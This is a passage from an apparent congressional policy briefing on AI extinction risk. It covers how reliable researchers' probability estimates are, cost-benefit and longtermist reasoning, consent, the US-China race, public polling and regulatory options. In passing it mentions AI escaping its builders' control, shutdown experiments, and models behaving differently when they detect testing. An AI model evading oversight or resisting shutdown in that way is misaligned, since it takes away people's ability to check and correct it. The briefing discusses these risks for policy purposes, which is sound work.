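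The median can also jump when opinion has hardly changed. On AI Impacts' general question, it doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People like round numbers, so many answer exactly 5% or 10%. When AI Impacts combined the three versions of its 2024 question, 51% of researchers had answered at least 10%. If one or two more in every hundred had answered below 10%, the median would have been below 10% too. A committee that polls its own witnesses should therefore publish every answer, not just the median.

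### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that these probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy because they could find no basis for them. There is no reference class (a set of similar past events), because humanity has never gone extinct or built a superintelligence. There is also no tested theory. Astronomers can use physics to predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but nobody has equations for what a superintelligence would do.

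That leaves the forecasters' own judgement, and no one has a record of success at forecasts like this. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers became known within months or a few years. It is also hard to tell good forecasters from poor ones when the events they forecast are rare. If one person always says 1% and another 0.1%, the first expects one disaster in a hundred comparable cases and the second probably none, so even a hundred cases might not show who was right.

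In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 when asked when machines could take over every occupation. The two questions are close in meaning, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. If wording can change a forecast about work by half a century, nobody should rely on the difference between 5% and 10% in a forecast about extinction.

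Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable (Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Hubinger's estimate is hard to falsify, because a 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance of survival, so humanity surviving to 2036 would not prove him wrong. But some of the steps towards extinction can be tested sooner. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks an AI system trying to make a deadly virus would probably fail because each stage of assembly has to go right. Scientists could study which of those stages AI already makes easier.

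In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies to the sceptics that policy already consists of bets on guesses about the future. A committee that votes down a safety rule acts as if the danger were too small to justify the cost, whether or not anyone mentions a number. President Trump said in September that he had no concerns about AI causing extinction, which is also a forecast. Grace does not claim the survey answers are reliable, and she would rather they led to more careful analysis than to action on the exact figures.

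She is right that a decision implies something about the probability, but it implies only a limit. Someone can oppose an expensive rule because the chance seems well below 1% without knowing whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. This is good advice for cheap measures such as reporting incidents, but it helps less with Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence permanently, because a member who believed Irving's 50% and one who believed a figure near zero would have good reason to vote differently.

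Comparing estimates under different conditions may be more useful to legislators than a single figure. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to assume rapid AI progress, both experts and superforecasters roughly doubled their estimates, and both optimists and pessimists thought slower progress would lower the risk. These are still only opinions, but they concern the pace of AI progress, which Congress could influence. Members should read the question forecasters were asked before using any such result, because the Institute has already had to correct its description of an earlier result, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

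### Who gives the numbers, and why

Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Some people called the post fear marketing, since a product that might end humanity sounds powerful. Others called it a blunder, and warnings of extinction do invite regulation and may frighten investors. Coxon, by contrast, accuses executives of sounding calmer in the press than in private, which would mean their public figures are too low. A committee could settle part of this by asking a company for its staff's written internal estimates.

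People who resign usually give up money, which is good evidence that they mean what they say, but they can still be wrong. Employees who see little danger have no reason to resign over it or to post about staying. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, an audience that a researcher who kept working because the risk seemed small would not have had.

Interviews with insiders have a similar problem. Palisade Research, the nonprofit behind the shutdown experiments, published twelve interviews in autumn 2026. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or higher, a number he considers absurdly high. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invited viewers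 to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

Concern also draws people into the subject. In February 2026, 59 people surveyed before a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who came to a public event at Harvard about the danger averaged 50.5% before anyone had spoken. A committee that excluded such people would lose most of those who know the arguments best, so it needs to hear other witnesses as well.

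AI Impacts tried to keep worried enthusiasts from dominating its 2023 survey. It mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation and paid people to take part. It also looked at researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as everyone else's. This is strong evidence that worried enthusiasts did not produce the result. It also raises a doubt, because some people who had hardly considered the question may have used 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

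A researcher who gives a high probability of extinction may not consider it their main concern. Portfolio cites another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

### Questions for witnesses

*What event does your figure describe, by what date, and what does it assume that companies and governments will do?*

An informative answer would give separate figures for extinction and for a permanent loss of control, each with a date, and show how the figures change if Congress passes the rule under discussion. A witness who only wants to express serious worry should say so and withdraw the number.

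*What could we learn in the next two years that would halve your figure, and what would double it?*

The witness should name results that would change the figure and that outsiders could check. For example, the figure might halve if independent testers found that several generations of models behaved just as well when they did not detect that they were being tested. It might double if AI systems completed months of research without supervision while their written reasoning became unreadable. A witness who calls the risk effectively zero should say what would raise it to 1%, because doubling a figure near zero barely changes it. If no evidence would change the figure, the committee should give it little weight.

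*Which dated predictions about AI have you made before, how did they turn out, and what would you or your employer gain if we believed this one?*

A witness's account of their past forecasts is more useful if it includes the wrong ones. Amodei could report how his 2023 forecast about biological weapons turned out, and a sceptic could list the abilities they wrongly said AI would not have by now. A good record on such questions is a reason to listen to the witness's account of the next few years, but it cannot confirm a probability of extinction. The witness should also disclose any shares, grants or book contracts that depend on how seriously people take the danger.

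## How much risk is acceptable, and who may accept it

A committee that trusted a witness's estimate of the risk would still have to decide how to respond. A 1% chance of extinction might justify anything from a research budget to a complete halt in AI development. The choice depends on what people would gain by taking the risk, and on whether anyone has the right to take it for them.

### What governments pay to save a life

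Federal agencies weigh costs against deaths whenever they write a rule on car brakes or air pollution. They use a figure called the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. Economists infer these amounts from surveys or from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year, currently sets the figure at $14.2 million. This means that if 10,000 people each paid $1,420 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, they would pay $14.2 million in total and prevent one death on average.

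Suppose a programme would cut the chance that AI kills all 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%. On average this would save 340,000 lives, worth about $4.8 trillion at $14.2 million each. The programme would pass the test if it cost less than that, even without counting foreigners or people not yet born.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion with more cautious numbers. They consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They assume the package would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points. Each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save about 181,500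 American lives on average.

They then choose assumptions that count against their own case. Valuing each life at only $7 million gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. If the government also pays everything now and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion, still well above the cost. Around 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive.

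The weak point of the argument is its assumption that the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which they consider a low bar. They estimate the total risk at about 1.85%, so the package would need to remove only about a twentieth of it. But more than half of that estimate comes from AI, which they call the most speculative of the dangers.

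A member who quotes this result in a debate on AI should know that most of the money would go on pandemics, and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. At the official value of a life, and before any discounting, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills every American by about two in a million. A committee can accept that without a precise probability of extinction, but it needs some reason to think the money would reduce the risk.

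### Why not spend even more?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares the risk from AI with the risk from Covid-19. The disease killed roughly 0.3% of the people it infected, and Americans gave up about 4% of a year's economic output to reduce that risk. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year.

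How much a government should spend also depends on whether spending works. In Jones's model, the amount spent on safety relative to the amount people consume should equal three quantities multiplied together:

- the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, which he puts at 0.01 as a cautious guess
- the risk itself, which he puts at 1%
- the value of a person's remaining life, which he puts at 180 times what that person consumes in a year

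The product is 1.8%. When he varied the assumptions, spending at least 1% of output every year was worthwhile in most cases, even when he gave no weight to future generations. That is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). The exceptions were mostly cases where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

Nobody knows whether money would reduce the risk much. Jones's central case assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of the danger, and that spending a year of national output would achieve half of that reduction. He has no data for either figure. His result supports the claim that current spending is too low more strongly than it supports the figure of $310 billion, because AI safety may not have enough competent researchers to use that much money well.

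Cost-benefit analysis has other limits. The value of a statistical life is estimated from people's choices about tiny risks, and few people could pay $14.2 million to avoid certain death. Even the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk in the worked example implies a payment of $14,200 for every American, or $56,800 for a family of four, which many families could not afford. The method also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain deaths of one person in a thousand. Jones acknowledges that many people instinctively consider the chance of everyone dying worse.

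The method is easier to apply to spending than to restrictions on AI. A research programme costs money, but a rule that delays powerful AI might also delay a cure for cancer. A committee considering such a rule would need to count the deaths the delay might cause as well as those the rule would prevent.

### What future generations would add

In 2013 Nick Bostrom put numbers on Derek Parfit's point that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, each for a century, there would be 10 million billion future lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average.

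William MacAskill defends a version of this view, called longtermism, in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. It depends on the claims that the future could contain an enormous number of people, that their lives would probably be good, and that a future with more good lives is better. Toby Ord adds reasons that do not depend on how many people will live in the future. In *The Precipice* (2020), he describes humanity as a partnership in which each generation inherits the work of earlier ones, so a generation that let the partnership end would also fail the people who built it.

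#### Discounting

Economists usually value future benefits less than present ones. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a life saved a century from now counts for about 1/870 of a life saved today, while at 2% it counts for about a seventh.

Discounting money makes sense because a dollar invested today can become several dollars later. Parfit objected to treating lives the same way, since a person born in 2126 will not suffer less because of the date. His objection to discounting for time alone is convincing. A government may still discount for uncertainty, because something else might wipe out those future people, or they might solve the problem themselves.

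#### Duties to people who may never exist

Many people think morality is about making people happy, and that nobody has a duty to create more happy people. On this view, extinction is terrible for those who die, but people who would have been born later lose nothing because they never exist.

The view fits ordinary beliefs about having children, since a couple wrongs no one by choosing not to have any. But a policy that used up the world's resources would also change who met whom and which children were born. The people living in misery two centuries later would not exist without it, so the view seems to imply that the policy harmed none of them, which is hard to believe. A committee can avoid the dispute for most purposes, because the calculations above already support action for the sake of people alive now.

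#### Thorstad's arithmetic

In a 2023 article, "High Risk, Low Reward", David Thorstad accepts much of longtermism's moral outlook but argues that its supporters' calculations are wrong. If humanity faced a 20% chance of extinction in every century, for example, it could expect to survive four more centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk but none of the later risk would raise the average to five, a gain of one century rather than a billion years.

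If the risk is 1% per century, the gain is still one century, because the average rises from 99 centuries to 100. High risk makes the future short, so saving it is worth less than the astronomical figures imply.

Longtermists can reply that this century is unusually dangerous and later ones will be safer. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, eliminating a 20% risk now would gain an expected 200 centuries. But they have to explain why later risk would be so low. Some think a well-aligned superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers. That may be true, but it depends on AI that does not exist yet, and Thorstad is right to ask for evidence.

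#### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

If policy followed Bostrom's 2013 calculation literally, almost any programme could win funding by claiming to reduce the chance of extinction very slightly. Nobody could check whether a grant had lowered that chance by a millionth of a percentage point. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet in return for an unimaginably large reward, and you hand it over because there is a tiny chance the promise is true.

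Many people who worry about AI answer that their probabilities are not tiny, and several witnesses have given figures of 10% or more. But a bill should be judged by how much it would reduce the risk, which could be a tiny amount even if the danger is large. Its sponsors should therefore explain how it would prevent a disaster, such as by giving inspectors the power to stop a dangerous training run.

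Shulman and Thornley, who have some sympathy with longtermism, also think it goes too far as a basis for policy. A government that gave overwhelming weight to the loss of future generations might cut Social Security and medical care to pay for self-sustaining underground colonies, and voters would remove it. They recommend that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and add whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think could build extensive refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start again.

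Citizens may care more than this suggests. In a 2019 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences. Such a large change also means that many had no settled opinion.

### Better safe than sorry?

Precautionary principles can guide action when there is no reliable probability. The weakest versions only rule out uncertainty as a reason for delay. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Hardly anyone objects to applying this principle to AI, where it would support incident reporting or safety research.

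Hans Jonas argued that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity. People may risk their own lives for a great benefit, but future people cannot agree to a bet that might prevent them from existing. On his view, a 1% chance of extinction would rule out a project however much good it might do.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option could do serious harm. Nuclear power carries a risk of accidents, for example, but banning it may lead to more deaths from coal smoke. Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they notice some risks and ignore others.

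Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington, tried to save the principle in 2006 by limiting when it applies. Borrowing three conditions from John Rawls, he argued that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome if

- they have no reliable probabilities
- they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the safe option
- the other options could have unacceptable results

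He also required that the feared outcome be realistic, to exclude wild speculation.

AI plausibly meets the condition about probabilities, and extinction is plainly unacceptable. Most of the disagreement is about the gains. Someone who expects better chatbots and higher profits could give them up without much regret, but someone who expects a cure for their child's disease could not. A witness who invokes the precautionary principle should therefore say what people would lose by waiting.

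### What waiting could cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues this point much more forcefully than Sunstein did. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill them and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to choose between a dangerous operation and a condition that will eventually kill them, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Stuart Russell and others use.

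His simplest model compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that everyone keeps the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any extinction risk below about 97%.

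The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure, which Bostrom assumes. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to about 33%. In more detailed versions of the model, where safety improves over time, Bostrom finds that a delay is often worthwhile. The best delay is usually a few years at most, but when very high risk is combined with slow safety research, it is sometimes better to wait much longer or never launch. Under many assumptions, he prefers to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

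*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive today. In an online discussion, a critic complained that the paper's calculation assumed away nearly all the moral and practical problems. One reply was that this approach may be part of a more complicated view, and not the position its author would endorse overall. Another was that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view, because they care relatively little about people in other countries.

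In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he might be expected to benefit from faster medical progress.

The patient in the surgery comparison chooses the operation for himself, and only he dies if it fails. An AI company, however, would be risking the lives of 8 billion people, most of whom have not agreed, and some of whom are healthy children with 80 years ahead of them. Bostrom's argument is a good reason to consider the harm caused by delay, but it does not give a company permission to decide for everyone else.

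### Jones's model of growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much danger would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. He imagines AI that raises living standards by 10% a year, compared with about 2% in recent American history, but has a 1% chance of ending the world in each year of use.

He measures the value of a year of life as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. For an average American, the multiple is about six. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as the multiple is lower than the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the limit is ten, so people should start using the AI. The multiple rises as they get richer, and they should stop when it reaches ten. If the risk is 2% a year, the limit is five, which is below six, so they should never start.

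When people should stop running the AI depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its appeal. If the appeal fades slowly, they should run it for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If it fades faster, at a rate economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction and a 57% rise in consumption.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which people either adopt AI permanently or do without it. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

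| What people get if it goes well | Extra wealth loses value slowly | Faster | Faster still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and half the usual death rate | 57.2% | 29% | 26.5% |

In the two right-hand columns, unlimited wealth is barely better than fast growth, because money can only do so much for someone. Longer life makes a far greater difference. The last row assumes that life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years, and people who would live that long could reasonably accept much more risk.

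Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the limit on acceptable risk. With unlimited consumption and no change in the death rate, it lowers the middle column's limit from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the limit from 30.4% to 91.2%, because huge numbers of future people would live longer too.

Jones says he made up his annual risks for illustration and does not claim to know whether anyone should shut AI down. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which could provide the same benefits later at a lower risk. It is most useful to a committee for showing that "huge benefits" is too vague. On the more cautious assumptions, economic growth justifies a risk of a few per cent at most. A witness who promises much longer lives needs evidence that AI can deliver them.

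How much risk people would accept also depends on their circumstances. Jones points out that people with low incomes gain most from growth and might accept more risk than the rich. But this holds only if the growth reaches them, and his model gives everyone the same share.

### Who may take the risk?

Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses even when they fall on different people. If a factory made its owners rich by exposing its neighbours to a deadly gas, the neighbours would not accept a positive total as justification.

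In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who defended strong individual rights, considered letting people impose a risk if they compensate anyone they harm. He saw that this fails for some harms, because people would live in fear of them even if they expected payment, and no one can compensate the dead. Extinction is the extreme case, since it would leave no victims to compensate, no courts to order payment and no company to make it. Any compensation would have to come in advance.

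But a ban on imposing any risk without consent would make ordinary life impossible. A pilot who flies over a town puts everyone below in slight danger without asking them. Nozick admitted he could find no principled place to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable probabilities of harm.

A low probability does not make a risk acceptable when the whole world is exposed to it. In a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he had decided before the first atomic test that the project would stop if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above about three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive, even that limit meant around 7,000 expected deaths. Other physicists have said the danger was never that great. Whatever the true figure, a few scientists and officials judged the risk in secret, without giving anyone else a say.

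Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, offers a better test than a fixed number. He thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair social arrangement that benefits the person exposed. Driving passes this test fairly easily because most people gain from roads, drivers must follow rules, and each driver accepts danger from the others in return for the freedom to drive.

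Frontier AI may not pass Hansson's test. People with no internet access share the danger of extinction but get few of the benefits, and workers who lose their jobs may end up worse off. A developer could reply that medical discoveries would eventually help everyone. To satisfy Hansson, the developer would have to show how the arrangement makes this happen, perhaps through taxes or guaranteed access.

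Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered the study of acceptable risk, estimated in 1969 that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones with similar benefits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers are now trying to set acceptable levels of risk themselves, without democratic deliberation. Starr's estimate is relevant because everyone except the developers faces the risk involuntarily.

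### Can voters give permission for everyone?

Asking 8 billion people individually is impossible, and one refusal would block everything. Democratic authorisation is a more practical form of consent, in which people decide together through institutions they can later replace.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sets out when someone with the power to decide alone has a stronger moral reason to hand the decision to a democratic process:

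- the decision affects other people
- those people can't easily opt out
- the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process

A business decision that risks extinction meets all three conditions more clearly than almost any other. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws on the democratic theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas to make a similar claim, that people affected by public decisions should help make them.

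The philosopher Seth Lazar separates three questions about any power: what it is for, how people use it and who holds it. A company might have an excellent purpose and careful safety procedures and still be the wrong body to decide for everyone. In a 2024 essay, Lazar and Alex Pascal asked whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. Vallor's argument about legitimacy also supports asking this, because people cannot govern a power if they can only choose how to adapt to it. In Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* (2023), the political theorist Elke Schwarz said that power was already so concentrated that people had no way to refuse AGI collectively.

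Democratic authorisation has problems of its own. Congress answers to about 4% of the world's population, but its decision would also expose the other 96% to the risk. Children and people not yet born cannot vote. A majority also cannot authorise just anything. If 60% of voters were willing to risk everyone's life for a chance at much longer lives, the other 40% would have a serious complaint.

These objections limit what a vote in Congress can achieve, but they don't make a company's decision any more legitimate, since a board of directors answers to far fewer people. They are reasons to prefer rules that a later Congress can reverse, agreements with other countries, and a stricter limit on irreversible harms than on ordinary ones. They also mean members should not treat the absence of a law as permission, because Congress has never voted on how much danger the public will accept.

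The people deciding whether to deploy AGI may also have unusual reasons to accept the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that people who care mainly about their own survival would rationally accept more risk than is good for humanity. An elderly billionaire with one chance at a much longer life could be one of them.

### If America holds back, will China go ahead?

The usual argument against American restraint is that it would not prevent the risk, because China would build the same systems, perhaps less carefully, and gain the resulting power. Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith were making a form of this argument by 2023, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. President Trump also regards the industry as critical to global competition and has resisted measures that might hinder it.

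In this argument, the two countries face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both might prefer that everyone slow down, but if each would do better by racing whatever the other did, both will race and end up worse off. The usual solution is an agreement that each side can check.

If superintelligence would probably escape its builder's control and kill everyone, including the builder, there is no benefit in reaching it first. Each country would then be glad to stop if it was confident that the other would stop too, so the main task would be to create that confidence. Beall told the House that any country could lose this race.

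Whether hurrying reduces the risk can depend on whether America would finish first without it. To use invented numbers, suppose a careful American project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a hurried one 15% and a Chinese one 20%. If America can finish first only by hurrying, then hurrying lowers the risk from 20% to 15%. If America would finish first anyway, hurrying raises the risk from 5% to 15%. A witness who says that the country must race should therefore have an estimate of its lead.

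| Fact to establish | Favours racing | Favours restraint |
|---|---|---|
| The main danger | The wrong government controls a system that obeys it | Nobody can control the system |
| The American lead | Too short to allow any delay | Long enough for careful testing |
| China's response | Its developers would carry on regardless | They would slow down too, or depend on American research and chips |
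| Checking an agreement | Either side could cheat unnoticed | Each could monitor the other's large data centres |
| The cost of safety work | Years of delay | Weeks of delay |

Xue Lan has doubts about the race, and Gallego doubts whether China would let AI agents operate unchecked. Their doubts are relevant to these facts but don't prove that China would keep an agreement. Intelligence agencies may know more, so a committee could ask for a classified briefing on China's progress and then question witnesses in public about the rest.

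Competition adds danger even when every developer is careful. Shulman and Thornley cite research on the "winner's curse", which here means that the developer most likely to release a dangerous system is the one that most underestimates the danger. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the same system safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one releases it is about 41%. Adding developers raises that chance, so a race inside the United States would be dangerous even without Chinese competition.

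The competition argument is strongest against a permanent halt by one country and weakest against measures that cause little delay, such as reporting incidents. It is also no substitute for the consent of the people put at risk. At most it shows that they would face a similar danger whatever America did, which excuses building the system only if doing so does not make the danger worse.

### What Americans say they want

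An AP-NORC poll in September 2026 found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it too slow. Roughly three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it was too fast. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

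CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,051 adults in the same month. Most feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most also thought that the United States had to develop it faster than China.

The public wants AI developed carefully and also wants America to stay ahead of China, and these aims may conflict. America can slow down and stay ahead only if its lead is long enough or China slows down too. In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked 1,001 voters whether they preferred careful development or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. Making people choose can hide the conflict, because CBS found that many people also want to stay ahead.

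Earlier polls found similar attitudes. In 2023, 72% of voters in a survey by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, wanted to slow AI down. In a later survey for the same group, 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported a 2025 Axios Harris poll in which 77% of people preferred that companies get AI right even if progress was slower. Pollsters asked different questions each time, so the figures can't show whether support has risen or fallen.

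Voters agree much less about who should oversee AI. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% preferred the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A member of Congress can fairly cite the polls as evidence that the public has not accepted the present pace, but not as a mandate for any particular rule. Some campaigners want much more than a slowdown. WPXI reported that a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign in early December, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development.

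### Questions for witnesses

*What is the highest chance of human extinction you would accept for the benefits you expect from AI, and how would your answer change if we could have the same benefits ten years later at half the risk?*

An informative answer would give a number for the acceptable risk and treat higher incomes separately from longer lives, because Jones found that the two justify very different amounts of risk. The witness should say who would receive the benefits and what evidence there is that they would occur. A witness who would accept no risk should say how many people might die during the delay from diseases that AI might have cured, and why delaying is still the better choice.

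*Who gave your company permission to expose people who are not its customers to this danger, and how could they withdraw it?*

A useful answer would name a law, an elected body or an agreement that permits the company to take the risk, and describe what would make the company stop. An executive who replies that the benefits will be enormous has not answered the question. If the executive says nobody gave permission, the committee should ask what form of authorisation the company would accept, and whether it would obey a refusal.

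*If China agreed to stop developing more powerful AI tomorrow, and we could verify that it had, would you support stopping here?*

A witness who says yes is relying on the competition argument and should explain what verification would require and how long the American lead is. A witness who says no has other reasons for going ahead, such as profit or medical progress, and the committee can ask for a defence of them that doesn't mention China.

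## Which rules a committee could consider

A member who concludes that the public has not accepted the danger still has to decide what to require of developers. The proposals range from a signed promise to a ban with prison sentences of up to 20 years. In early December WPXI reported that several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress, but that there was no clear agreement on which ideas might become law.

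### Voluntary commitments

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord consists mostly of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, but leaves room for regulation later. In June, Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

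Voluntary measures can start at once, and companies can try out a safeguard before Congress requires it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies also copy good practices from one another. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. But he admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that spreading these practices doesn't justify the speedup, because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

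Hours after Amodei published his essay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the limits could change as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the models.

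Altman and Brockman would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that typically gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists other serious gaps in the plan, which doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

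Competitors who agree to slow down together might also break antitrust law. Amodei has suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

The main weakness of a promise is that a company can drop it when keeping it becomes expensive. Even a company that keeps its promise may not know whether its competitors are keeping theirs, which OpenAI gives as a reason for wanting shared standards. Defenders of the accord can reply that companies can revise a promise in a week, while Congress may take years to correct a bad law. That is a good reason to test new safeguards voluntarily, but a voluntary accord does not bind a company that refuses to join.

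A committee could ask a company witness, "Which of your voluntary commitments has cost your company the most, and what would happen to you if you dropped it next month?" A convincing witness would name a delayed product or lost revenue, and a consequence more serious than bad publicity.

### Disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers

A disclosure law would require developers to publish assessments of their models' risks and report serious incidents. California already requires some of this, and New York will from January. Amodei wants companies to assess a frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The assessments before release matter because OpenAI had not released the internal model involved in most of the July attack.

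If a company reports a failure, its report could help other companies avoid the same one, and officials would know when they need to act, though disclosure alone does not make a model safer.

A company can meet a reporting requirement with a long report that reveals very little. thezvi does not see how to word the requirement so that a determined company could not get around it. He complains that even Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law alongside the one it uses itself. Companies also worry that detailed reports would help hackers and competitors. A law could address this by requiring companies to send the full report to an agency and publish a shorter version, and independent auditors could check whether the report is honest.

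Employees may be the first to know that a report is misleading. Whistleblower laws often protect people who report lawbreaking, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill that would also protect people who report a serious danger to public safety that their company has failed to address. Employers fear that such a law would let disgruntled staff give away trade secrets. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting employees who report to regulators or to Congress, but not those who publish their concerns online.

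A committee could ask a company's witness how many serious incidents the company recorded this year, how many it reported to anyone outside, and who decided which to report. The numbers would be informative even if the witness could describe the incidents only in a closed session.

### Independent audits and embedded evaluators

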